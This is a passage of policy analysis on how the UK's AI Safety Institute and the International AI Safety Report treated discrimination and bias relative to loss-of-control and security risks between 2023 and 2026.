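The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of its summit at Bletchley Park. Three of the summit's four discussions of risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said they did not mean to play down bias and misinformation, which they thought existing international processes and national governments could handle better. The institute's founding plan nevertheless listed tests for biased outputs and discrimination alongside loss of control.

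In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued its research on keeping AI under control, and that July it launched a £15 million alignment project.

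Here a public body with limited staff kept one concern and gave up the other, which is better evidence for Crawford and Calo than anything in the survey experiments. The government could answer that Britain has separate regulators for equality and data protection, much as the EU's AI Act has separate duties for hiring software and for the most capable models. This division protects people only if those regulators have the money and technical skill to test AI systems themselves.

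The International AI Safety Report began at the same summit. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the British institute provides its secretariat. The first full edition, published in January 2025, classed bias, unreliability and loss of control as malfunctions. This classification gives a specific reason to discuss them together, which is that in each case a system does something its developers or users did not intend. The White House subcommittee had similarly claimed that fairness and safety are related problems, and the report extends that claim to loss of control. The category does not fit a score that is unfair even when it works as intended.

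The second edition, published in February 2026, still groups unreliability and loss of control under malfunctions but no longer has a separate section on bias. It covers only emerging risks, those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do.

Both institutions dropped discrimination in particular. They continued to cover criminal uses of AI, including fraud, which harm people now, and the report's second edition also has a section on jobs, so a preference for the future over the present does not explain these changes very well. The British government mentioned discrimination together with freedom of speech, which suggests that ministers wanted to keep the institute out of political disputes. If so, an institute with no concern about superintelligence might also have dropped bias.
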